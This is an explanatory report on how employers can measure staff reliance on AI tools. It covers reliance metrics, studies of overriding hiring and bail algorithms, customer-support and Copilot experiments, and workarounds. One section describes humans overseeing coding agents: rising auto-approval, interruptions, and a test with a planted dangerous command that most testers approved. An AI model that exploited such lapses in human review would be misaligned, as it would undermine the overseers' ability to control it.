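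Most of the evidence behind these measures comes from settings unlike the insurer's. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online for short tasks, and seven used a simulated AI. Most measured single sessions, so they provide little evidence of how reliance changes after months with the same tool.

### Separating how often people follow the AI from when they follow it

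Relative reliance scores a decision by its outcome, which can be unfair. Say the assistant is right on 95% of complaints of a certain type, while Ana, working alone, is right on 70%. Following the assistant is sensible if she has no particular reason to doubt it, but when it is wrong, the formulas still count her choice as a failure.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They treat each decision as a choice between the person's own first answer and the AI's. They measure reliance on the AI as the probability that the person chooses its answer when the two differ, which is the switch rate. To judge whether that rate is appropriate, they calculate four scores. The scores can be expressed as accuracy, as here, or as money if some mistakes cost more than others.

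- The baseline comes from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever does better overall. For both complaints teams it is 80%, from always following the AI.
- The benchmark is what a rational decision-maker would achieve by choosing between the two answers case by case. It can be at most 90% here, because neither answer is right in 20 of the 200 cases.
- The constrained benchmark describes a rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the team did, but who picks the best cases in which to do so.
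- The actual score is what the team achieved.

Two formulas then split up the difference between the benchmark and the actual score:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

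Both teams switched in 50 of their 80 disagreements. A perfect chooser who had to switch 50 times could use 40 switches to take all the AI's correct answers and the other ten on cases where both answers were wrong. The chooser would still reach 90% accuracy, so neither team has any reliance loss. Team A's discrimination loss is (90 − 80) ÷ (90 − 80), or 100%, and Team B's is (90 − 88) ÷ (90 − 80), or 20%.

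A third team, Team C, accepts everything, as Ben does, and also gets 80% of its letters right. There is only one way to follow the AI every time, so Team C's constrained benchmark is 80%, its reliance loss is 100% and its discrimination loss is zero. Teams A and C have the same accuracy but need different help. Team C should follow the AI less often. Team A already follows it about as often as it should, but needs a way to recognize the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. A general warning to be more skeptical could lead Team A to reject more good advice.

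The 90% benchmark is a high estimate because it assumes that a rational decision-maker could always tell which answer was right. If the complaint files lacked the information to reveal some of the AI's errors, nobody could have caught those errors, and Team A would deserve less blame. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a range. For the upper limit, they assume that the outcome of each case can be known from its details. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and assume that the rational decision-maker learns only what usually works in each group.

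Guo and colleagues then applied the method to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school entrance test with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

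In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. An employer should check for this before interpreting either kind of loss, because when the benchmark is barely above the baseline, both formulas divide by a tiny number and trivial differences become large percentages.

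The framework has limits that matter in an office. It doesn't cover people who combine their own answer with the AI's to produce a third, which is routine in writing. Discrimination loss also has two possible causes, since Ana could misjudge either the AI's chance of being right or her own. Guo and colleagues add that an attempt to reduce one kind of loss will probably also affect the other.

### The Offloading Score for open-ended work

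Someone can accept parts of an AI's letter or computer program and reject others. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a user may adopt the AI's argument but not its recommendation, or the other way round, and that the AI's influence may build up over many exchanges. They suggest comparing drafts with final texts, for instance by counting edits or scoring how similar their meanings are. These comparisons measure how the text changed, but don't capture the planning and checking around it.

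Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, instead estimate how much of the work a person handed to the AI. Their method, published in May, compares what the person did with an imagined version of the same task without AI:

1. Software records the user's clicks and keystrokes, with screenshots.
2. Language models turn the recording into a list of n steps, such as writing a function or testing a page.
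3. A model marks the steps in which the user had help from AI.
4. For each marked step, the model writes out what an average person would have done to reach the same point without AI. One step may become several.
5. Putting these steps in place of the marked ones produces an imagined workflow of m steps.

The score is the fraction of steps that the AI saved:

offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

For example, Ben might answer a complaint in three steps: he opens it, asks the assistant for a draft and sends the draft. Ana takes eight, because she also opens the policy, compares the deadline with it, corrects the deadline, rewrites a paragraph and rereads the letter. Without AI, an average person might need five steps to produce the draft: find an old letter, outline a reply, write it, add the deadline and proofread. Replacing the request for a draft with those five steps gives Ben an imagined workflow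 of 7 steps and Ana one of 12. His score is (7 − 3) ÷ 7, or 57%, and hers is (12 − 8) ÷ 12, or 33%. Ben's score is higher because the four steps the assistant saved each of them are a larger share of his workflow.

To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues had 40 freelance programmers build small web applications, such as a break timer or a recipe finder, with whatever AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research found that people rely on tools more when they are short of time, so if the score is valid, it should be higher in the one-hour group. The average was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.018).

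Simpler measures distinguished the two groups less clearly. AI had written 15.2% of the final code in the one-hour group and 5.2% in the other, but results varied so much between individuals that this difference could be chance (p = 0.072). Self-reported mental effort was almost the same in both groups. The number of exchanges with the AI was almost unrelated to the time limit, which gives employers a reason to doubt prompt counts as a measure of reliance.

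Another of their results suggests that the imagined workflow may be unnecessary. Steps involving AI made up 16.4% of the work in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group, also a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Calculating that share requires only the first three stages of the method. Padmakumar and colleagues did not include it among the simpler measures they compared with the score, so it is unclear how much the imagined workflow adds.

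They also tested the simulated steps. Twenty participants each rated five of the AI-free alternatives that the model had written for their work, and gave about 85% of them at least three points out of five for plausibility. Simulated workflows for four short programming tasks resembled real people's workflows for the same task more than they resembled real workflows for other tasks. This comparison is a weak test because it shows that the model described the right kind of work, but not that it produced the right number of steps, and the score depends entirely on that number. A more direct test would have compared the simulated step counts with those of programmers who built the same applications without AI.

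The score stayed stable when the researchers changed the model's settings, switched to a smaller model or paraphrased some of the steps. It fell by 6.9%, 9.0% and 12.9% when they replaced 5%, 10% and 20% of the AI-assisted steps with human ones. This fall is reassuring but was almost guaranteed, because such replacements increase n and leave m about the same.

A high score does not by itself mean over-reliance. After the task, participants answered ten questions about how their own code worked. People with higher scores understood their code slightly less well, but the correlation was only −0.145, too weak to distinguish from zero with 40 people. It strengthened to −0.440 after the researchers left out 11 participants who had offloaded a lot and understood their code well anyway. The second figure is much less convincing because the researchers chose whom to exclude after seeing the results.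 Heavy use may have been a way for the excluded participants to learn. Five of them said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the model to avoid getting stuck in a single line of thinking.

The main drawback for the insurer is that the method needs a recording of the screen and keyboard, which is far more intrusive than ordinary telemetry. The recording would still miss any checking Ana does away from the screen, so her score would be too high. The comparison with an average person also suits some staff badly, because an expert might have written the letter in two steps and a beginner might not have managed it at all.

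### Getting the facts that ordinary logs lack

Lee's formulas require a log that contains the person's first decision, the AI's recommendation, the final decision and the correct answer. Usage dashboards like those from Microsoft and GitHub don't include the first decision or the correct answer, and they can't show what would have happened without AI. An organization can obtain all three, but doing so has drawbacks.

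To record Ana's first answer, the assistant can hold back its advice until she has entered it. She only needs to enter the points that matter, such as the refund and the appeal deadline, not write a whole letter. If this takes two minutes per decision, 200 decisions will take almost seven hours of staff time.

Delaying advice also changes the behavior the insurer wants to measure. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made a prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. A team measured this way may therefore look better at deciding how often to follow the AI than it normally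 is.

Hurried staff may also enter any answer just to unlock the advice, which would make the AI seem more influential than it is. People also sometimes change their minds on a second look without advice. The insurer could reduce these problems by delaying advice in a random tenth of cases and comparing the final answers with those in the rest. In a few of the delayed cases, it could ask for a second answer before showing the advice, to see how often people switch on their own.

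An expert can determine the correct answer for a sample of cases, ideally without seeing the AI's answer, since experts can defer to it too. Reviewing all 200 of Team A's decisions at half an hour each would take 100 hours. The insurer can save time by concentrating on the 80 cases where the first answer and the advice differed, because relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance depend only on these.

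The review should include some of the agreements, because people and AI can make the same mistake. Reviewing the 80 disagreements and a random 12 of the 120 agreements would take 46 hours. Each of the 12 would represent ten agreements, so one error among them would suggest about ten shared mistakes, with a wide margin of uncertainty. Lee suggests using disagreements and escalations as substitutes when correct answers are slow or expensive to obtain. These are easy to collect and help reviewers choose which cases to check, but reviewers can't tell from a disagreement alone who was right.

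**The alternative without AI.** Ana's first answer is an imperfect guide to how she would work without the assistant, because she may put less effort into it when she knows advice is coming. Withholding the advice completely in randomly chosen cases gives a better comparison. *Triage Score* (2026) uses this design with judges, who receive an algorithm's recommendation in only a random subset of cases. It compares decisions made by the judge alone, the judge with the AI, and the AI alone.

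Random selection makes the cases with and without advice similar on average, so a difference in decisions between the groups is evidence of the AI's effect. The method in *Triage Score* also assumes that, among cases with the same recorded facts, AI recommendation and access to advice, the judge's decision is unrelated to how the case would turn out under each option. This assumption would fail if judges acted on something important that the record leaves out, such as a defendant's manner in court. The insurer would face the same difficulty if Ana learned something on the phone and did not write it down.

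Withholding advice shows only the assistant's average effect. It might show that the assistant raises the share of correct letters from 70% to 80%, but not which letters Ana would have gotten wrong without it. Detecting a 10-point improvement reliably would take about 290 letters with the assistant and 290 without, or more than seven weeks of Ana's and Ben's combined output. If the assistant helps, some customers will get worse letters in the meantime. Staff may also paste the withheld cases into a chatbot on their phones, which would make the assistant seem less useful than it is. Staff who have used AI for a year may also be somewhat out of practice, so their unaided work might be worse than it was before the insurer introduced the assistant.

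The insurer could combine all three approaches in one study by randomly assigning 900 letters to immediate advice, delayed advice or no advice, with 300 in each group. Expert review of every letter would take 450 hours. That might be worthwhile once, before the insurer extends the assistant to a new kind of complaint, but few employers would pay for it continuously.

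## What have workplace records shown about following and overruling AI?

Few employers record a person's first answer or pay experts to check every decision, so researchers who study real workplaces have judged overrides mostly by what happened later, such as whether new employees stayed, released defendants returned to court or customers came back with the same problem. An override rate alone can't show whether people overruled an AI well, because someone who overrules it often may have poor judgment or may know things that the AI does not. Economists call such knowledge private information. An example is what a customer tells Ana on the phone.

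### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-center work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but left the choice to them. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 of some 400,000 applicants.

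Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over a better-rated one in the same pool. Because some pools offer more opportunities for exceptions than others, they divided the count by the largest number possible. Suppose four green and two yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The manager has chosen one yellow over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows and one green would have made six, the maximum, so the exception rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. The average rate across all pools was 22%.

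Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter, even after adjusting for the location, the local labor market and the mix of applicants. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have made better hires. Length of stay is a reasonable measure of success in these jobs because the median employee left after 99 days and had spent the first weeks in paid training.

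Hoffman and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for this pattern. One was that a manager's green applicants were unusually weak. To test this, they compared greens whom a manager passed over one month and hired later with the lower-rated people hired first. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and 4% longer than the yellows, though the estimate for yellows was too noisy to support a firm conclusion. The researchers also checked whether managers had accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. In the firms that recorded hourly output, exceptions were not associated with higher output.

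The firms' data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after all the green ones had declined looks the same in the data as one who ignored the green ones. Averaging over many applicant pools reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The results support the conclusion that mistakes or bias outweighed managers' private information on average, but they don't show that any particular exception was wrong.

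### Judges who overruled a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

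A lenient judge may overrule many of an algorithm's detention recommendations while agreeing entirely with it about which defendants are riskiest. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared that judge's releases with releasing the 80 defendants the algorithm scored as least risky. A judge who ranked defendants better than the algorithm would see less misconduct among those released.

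This comparison needs outcomes that don't exist, because a detained defendant cannot miss court or commit a new crime outside. To estimate them, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a given shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct of those released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone below that score.

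On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The judges who outperformed the algorithm overruled it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the override rate in this court gave almost no information about who was good at overriding.

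Angelova and colleagues tested whether private information explained the difference by building a second model that predicted judges' decisions from the facts available to the original algorithm. If a judge does better than a model of her own habits, the part of her decisions the model can't predict must contain something useful. The successful judges did better than their models, and the others did worse. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing about a different defendant's arrest for a violent crime.

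An insurer could not easily copy this study. The city's bail judges had one legal goal, to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, whereas a complaints team has to be fair, quick and economical at once. Even with almost 38,000 cases, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify reliably who was good, so an employer with a few hundred overrides per person could not reliably rank its staff this way.

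Judges may also follow an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the person making it. For instance, a judge can point to the recommendation if a release goes badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive election, judges facing the vote became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behavior after the election.

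Evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and colleagues in which algorithmic predictions made radiologists more likely to decide correctly, on average, only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the case. Context that the algorithm lacks is private information, and if a log omits it, reviewers cannot use the log to tell an informed correction from a mistake. Angelova and colleagues also cite research finding that doctors' departures from guidelines for a heart-rhythm disorder were mostly unjustified. Yet doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

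All these findings are outdated as measurements of AI. The bail algorithm added up points for facts such as age and prior arrests, and the hiring test sorted people into three color-coded categories. People who overruled a much better model would probably be wrong more often, unless they became correspondingly more selective about when to overrule it.

### Suggested replies in customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond carried out an early study of a language-model assistant whose suggestions staff could send, edit or ignore. Representatives used it while giving technical support to businesses. The study covered 5,179 of them, according to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). Newer and less skilled representatives benefited most, while the most experienced gained little.

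Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, read that result as consistent with an assistant that spreads the best representatives' practices to everyone else. If so, an expert may lose nothing by ignoring a suggestion, because she already knows what it contains. Her low rate of adherence, meaning how often she uses the suggestions, would not show that she has bad judgment or that she is correcting the AI.

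Ni and colleagues report a larger experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave an assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen representatives out of 5,940. All 5,940 had worked there for less than a year. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The researchers analyzed about 2.56 million chats, including those from the four weeks before the experiment.

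The log recorded whether representatives sent a suggestion with one click or copied and edited it first. If they read a suggestion and retyped it in their own words, the log counted it as unused. On an average day, a representative with access sent an unedited suggestion in about 22% of chats and an edited one in 7%. About 18% of representatives with access never used a suggestion, and 6% used one in every chat. Over the four weeks, the use of unedited suggestions rose steadily, while the use of edited ones stayed about level. Growing familiarity or less careful reading could explain the rise.

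Representatives chose when to use the assistant's suggestions, so comparing chats with and without them would have been misleading. Ni and colleagues first compared everyone who had access with everyone who didn't. Access raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Most chats handled by people with access involved no suggestion, so the researchers then used the random assignment to estimate the effect of actual use. They estimated that going from no use to use in every chat raised ratings by 0.184 points. The share of customers who returned with the same issue within three days did not change. The researchers note that the assistant gave staff no new powers to resolve complaints.

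Access had opposite effects on weaker and stronger representatives, which these averages don't show. The table gives the effects for representatives grouped by their customer ratings before the experiment.

| Earlier rating | Time to identify the issue | Customer rating | Dissatisfied customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | +0.812 | −21.5 points |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | +0.185 | −5.1 points |
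| Middle fifth | −10.9% | +0.076 | −2.1 points |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | −0.283 | +7.0 points |

The highest-rated fifth of representatives used the assistant's suggestions in 18.3% of their chats, compared with 39.3% for the lowest-rated fifth. Using the assistant made the highest-rated group's service worse, so their reluctance was sensible on average, even though on a usage dashboard they would look as if they needed training.

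Top performers were more reluctant to use the AI's suggestions in general, but hardly more selective about which ones they used. Ni and colleagues checked whether the AI's diagnosis matched the category that the representative recorded at the end of the chat. The top group used 19.7% of the suggestions that matched and 15.5% of those that didn't, a gap of 4.2 percentage points. The bottom group's gap was 3.4 points. This test could miss some of the AI's errors, because a representative who accepted a wrong diagnosis might also record it as the final category.

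The researchers attribute the harm mostly to time spent away from chats rather than to bad advice. Representatives often handled several chats at once, and using the assistant increased the time the top group spent away from a given chat by an estimated 27%. That estimate is statistically weak (p < 0.1), but their customers also waited longer for replies and more often came back within ten minutes, which is consistent with the explanation. If that explanation is right, even a perfect record of which suggestions people accepted would not have shown the problem.

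### Time on email, meetings and documents

The largest experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), recorded much less about each exchange but covered many more kinds of work. It followed 7,137 people at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm gave Copilot to a randomly chosen half of its participants for six months. Microsoft's telemetry recorded the times of emails, meetings and document edits, but not their content.

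People with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, from a starting average of 11.7 hours. Dillon and colleagues estimate a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31%, for people who became regular users because they had access, meaning they were active in at least half the weeks. They attribute the whole saving to these regular users, so the estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time. People answered about as many email conversations as before, which suggests that they did not save time by neglecting email.

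The software estimated email time by starting a session when someone opened an email and ending it after 15 minutes without them opening another. Someone who read a summary in Copilot's separate chat window instead of opening the emails would appear to have stopped working on email.

Meeting time did not change, although people used Copilot most often in Teams, Microsoft's video meeting program. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can reorganize their inboxes alone but need coworkers' agreement to shorten a meeting, and few of their coworkers had Copilot. However, the effects were not clearly different for people with more Copilot users around them. Regular users took about 25% less time to finish documents that several people edited, but documents with one author took as long as before. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, describes a modest increase in the number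 of Word documents people created, but Dillon and colleagues found only a small, statistically insignificant increase in the number they completed.

The records can't show whether anyone followed Copilot's advice, but they give reason to doubt that low use is a personal choice. The average person with access used Copilot in 41% of weeks, but firm averages ranged from 6.3% to 75%. A person's employer alone explained 25.6% of the variation in use, while their earlier habits in email, meetings and documents explained 11.8%. Training or management might account for the difference between firms, but the study had no data on either.

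*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) draws on broader and more recent company logs, linking records from ChatGPT's business service through March 2026 to staff roles and types of task. Staff at every level of seniority used the service, and those early in their careers used it especially intensively, much as newer representatives at Alibaba used suggestions more. Heavy use early in a career could reflect a greater need for help, more suitable tasks or more willingness to experiment.

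Some logs do not show whether anyone read the AI's answer. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* examined a human-resources search tool that gave an AI-written answer for 343 of 1,226 recorded queries over two weeks in 2025. The log recorded only that the answer was displayed, so an employee who read it, disbelieved it and phoned HR would look the same in the data as one who acted on it.

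### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Earlier coding tools logged each suggestion as accepted or not. Meta's CodeCompose had an acceptance rate of 22% and generated 8% of the company's code, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). A programmer could pass over a suggestion just by continuing to type, so the other 78% were hardly overrides in the judges' sense. With agents, the record consists instead of the permissions users grant, the work they interrupt and the objections they raise.

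In early 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users by default to approve each action, though they could switch on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% among newer users.

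Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions makes this more plausible than neglect. But anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months of signing up was an unusually heavy user, who may have preferred automatic approval from the start. The comparison would be more convincing if it followed the same people throughout.

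Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. This category is close to a measure of information that only the user had, but it also includes mistakes the agent could have avoided. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone. Counting every interruption as a rejection of the agent's judgment would therefore overstate how often users disagreed with it.

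Fewer interventions can be a good sign if results also improve. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models, easier requests and more practiced staff could each have contributed.

*Wink* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which one group of engineers had software that helped their coding agent recover from its own misbehavior and another group did not. With the software, engineers' interventions per session fell by 4.2%, and the share of the agent's tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Since the agent made fewer detectable errors, the engineers probably had less to correct. But *Wink* treats interventions as a direct measure of the oversight "required", which assumes that engineers intervened whenever they should have.

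### Earned trust or inattention

The number of approvals, like the number of prompts, can fall for more than one reason. Carla's agent may have proved reliable on routine commands, so that she now lets those run and checks the finished code. Or she may have grown tired of the requests and switched them off.

Approval rates are also hard to interpret, because they don't show whether reviewers rejected the right requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. If 3% of prompts should be rejected, a reviewer who rejects exactly those and one who rejects 3% at random would both approve 97%.

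Researchers can tell careful approval from habitual approval only if they know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting an automated check as an alternative to manual approval, and made it the default on several plans in August 2026. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than Carla would. Even so, the decline during a session suggests that frequent approval doesn't mean close supervision.

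Users behave differently when Claude asks them to approve a plan, rejecting 39% of plans. They may pay more attention to plans, or the plans may contain more to object to. Users also have more information that Claude lacks when they judge a plan, because only they know exactly what the work is for. Whether a file command is safe depends more on technical details, which Claude can often see as well as the user can.

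*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that people review requests less closely as a session's requests add up. The vendor's test supports this. The study also suggests that demanding supervision leads people to approve code they don't fully understand, rather than the reverse. If so, teaching Carla to read code better would help less than sending her fewer requests. The study also recommends letting low-risk actions proceed automatically and requiring approval only for risky ones. A company that adopted this policy would see approvals fall even if its programmers' trust and attention stayed the same.

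People who let an agent do more between instructions can also be more skilled. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it. One instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about twelve. Novices' sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

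These figures are evidence against the idea that delegation is generally careless. But Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it treated users' tendency to correct it, rather than be corrected by it, as one sign of expertise. The ratings therefore partly rest on the assumption that people who overrule the agent know better, which an employer would want to test. Anthropic also didn't know what happened to the code afterward.

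*SWE-chat* (2026) is an independent collection of coding-agent sessions in which users interrupted the agent or pushed back against its work after about half of their prompts. They pushed back at similar rates whether they shared the coding with the agent or left it all to the agent, a practice known as vibe coding. But vibe coding introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 in shared work and 0.12 in code that people wrote alone. People may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects, which could explain part of the gap. Still, frequent objections did not ensure that users caught the flaws, and researchers found the difference only by examining the code.

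## How can an organization tell when staff avoid or work around its AI?

Usage logs cover only the people who use the approved tool, and only while they are using it. The insurer also wants to know about staff who never open the assistant, use a different tool, conceal their use of AI, or use the assistant only to satisfy a manager. It has the opposite concern about staff who approve everything without reading it. Each of these five behaviors leaves evidence that also has an innocent explanation.

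| Behavior | Trace | Innocent explanation of the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| Never using the tool | A license with no recorded use | The tool doesn't suit the person's work, or the person is on leave |
| Using an unapproved tool | Little use of the approved tool, perhaps with visits to an outside chatbot | The person rarely needs AI, and the visits are personal |
| Using AI but hiding it | Recorded use by someone who tells a manager or a survey that they don't use AI | The person forgot, or didn't realize that a feature was AI |
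| Using the tool for show and redoing the work by hand | Many requests, but almost none of the AI's text in the finished work | The drafts were bad, or the person wanted a second opinion |
| Approving outputs without reading them | Approvals within seconds and almost no rejections | The outputs are routine, or the person read them in another window |

An employee who writes every letter without AI and one who pastes every complaint into a chatbot on her phone both appear as non-users in a usage report. Someone who requests drafts and throws them away can look like an enthusiastic user. Hiding AI use and using an unapproved tool are also separate behaviors, since one employee can hide her use of the approved assistant while another uses an unapproved one openly.

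Many employees who don't use AI say it isn't relevant to their work. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey covering 47 countries, 27% of employees said they never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said AI tools were not helpful, required or used for their work. Only 14% said their employer did not allow the tools, and 12% said they didn't trust them. Some of the 58% may underestimate what AI could do for them, but that would be a reason to show them how it could help rather than treat them as resisters.

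There is less evidence on AI use for show. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 918 US workers by a company that runs online calculators, found that 10% had told someone at work that they used AI for a task they had really done themselves. Only 4% chose a similar statement from a list of ways to resist AI in the same survey, so the figure depends heavily on how the question is asked. "Secretly" in the title refers to the 26% who had avoided or refused to use AI for a task without telling their manager or team. But 56% of all respondents said their workplace allowed AI without anyone pushing it, and 4% said it was compulsory, so most people had no obvious reason to report doing a task without AI.

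Approval times can help identify staff who approve the AI's work without reading it. Most people need more than a minute to read a 400-word letter, so an approval after five seconds is worth checking. A slow approval doesn't prove that someone read the letter, so a planted error, like the dangerous command in the test of coding-agent approvals, gives better evidence.

### What workarounds revealed in hospitals

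Hospitals faced the same problem with barcode scanners. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the package and the patient's wristband, and the system warns of any mismatch with the doctor's order. The nurse can override the system but has to give a reason. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five hospitals for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). They watched and interviewed nurses, attended staff meetings, analyzed how the process could fail and read the override logs. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes.

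In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of about 308,000 recorded doses. The most common reason they gave was that a barcode would not scan. But the logs supplied evidence for only three of the 15 workarounds, and the researchers found the rest by other methods.

Some workarounds left records that looked correct. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts and their belt rings, then scanned the copies. The system recorded that the nurse had confirmed the patient's identity, even if the patient was in another room. An insurer that relied on a "reviewed" box would have the same problem with Ben.

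The causes of the workarounds were mostly mundane. Carts didn't fit into patients' rooms, batteries died, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Sometimes a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. A pharmacy might send two 20-mg tablets when the scanner would accept only a single 40-mg one. Koppel and colleagues judged none of the workarounds malicious and concluded that, with rare exceptions, following a policy should be easier than working around it. One hospital group, for example, replaced the batteries in all its machines.

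Workarounds can be unsafe even when staff have good reasons for them. At the same four hospitals, alerts apparently led staff to change what they were doing 23,828 times in a year, and a nurse who scans a barcode on a doorjamb loses that protection. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* describes a nurse who left the noisy computer cart outside patients' rooms at night to avoid waking them, which meant she couldn't see warnings on its screen. The researchers never observed this workaround and learned of it only because she told them.

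A more recent study, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), links workarounds to workload. Observers accompanied 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew they were being watched, but not exactly what the observers were recording. The observers saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 drug administrations. That share is not comparable with the 10.3% from the American logs, because it includes many actions that an override log would omit.

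After adjustment for factors such as time of day and type of drug, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on wards with fewer. The nurses' experience made no clear difference. A few careless people would not easily explain this pattern, though busy wards may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

The insurer could look for similar patterns before it blames anyone. Suppose the complaints team uses an outside chatbot mainly for handwritten letters, because the approved assistant can't read scans. The assistant then lacks a feature the team needs, and a warning email wouldn't fix that. If one person uses the chatbot for every kind of task, even in quiet weeks, a fault in the assistant is less likely to be the reason.

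### How common shadow AI and concealment are

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School. Among those who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer (respondents could choose both). The 70% doesn't measure shadow AI, because some employers allow public tools, and 56% of AI users said they had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

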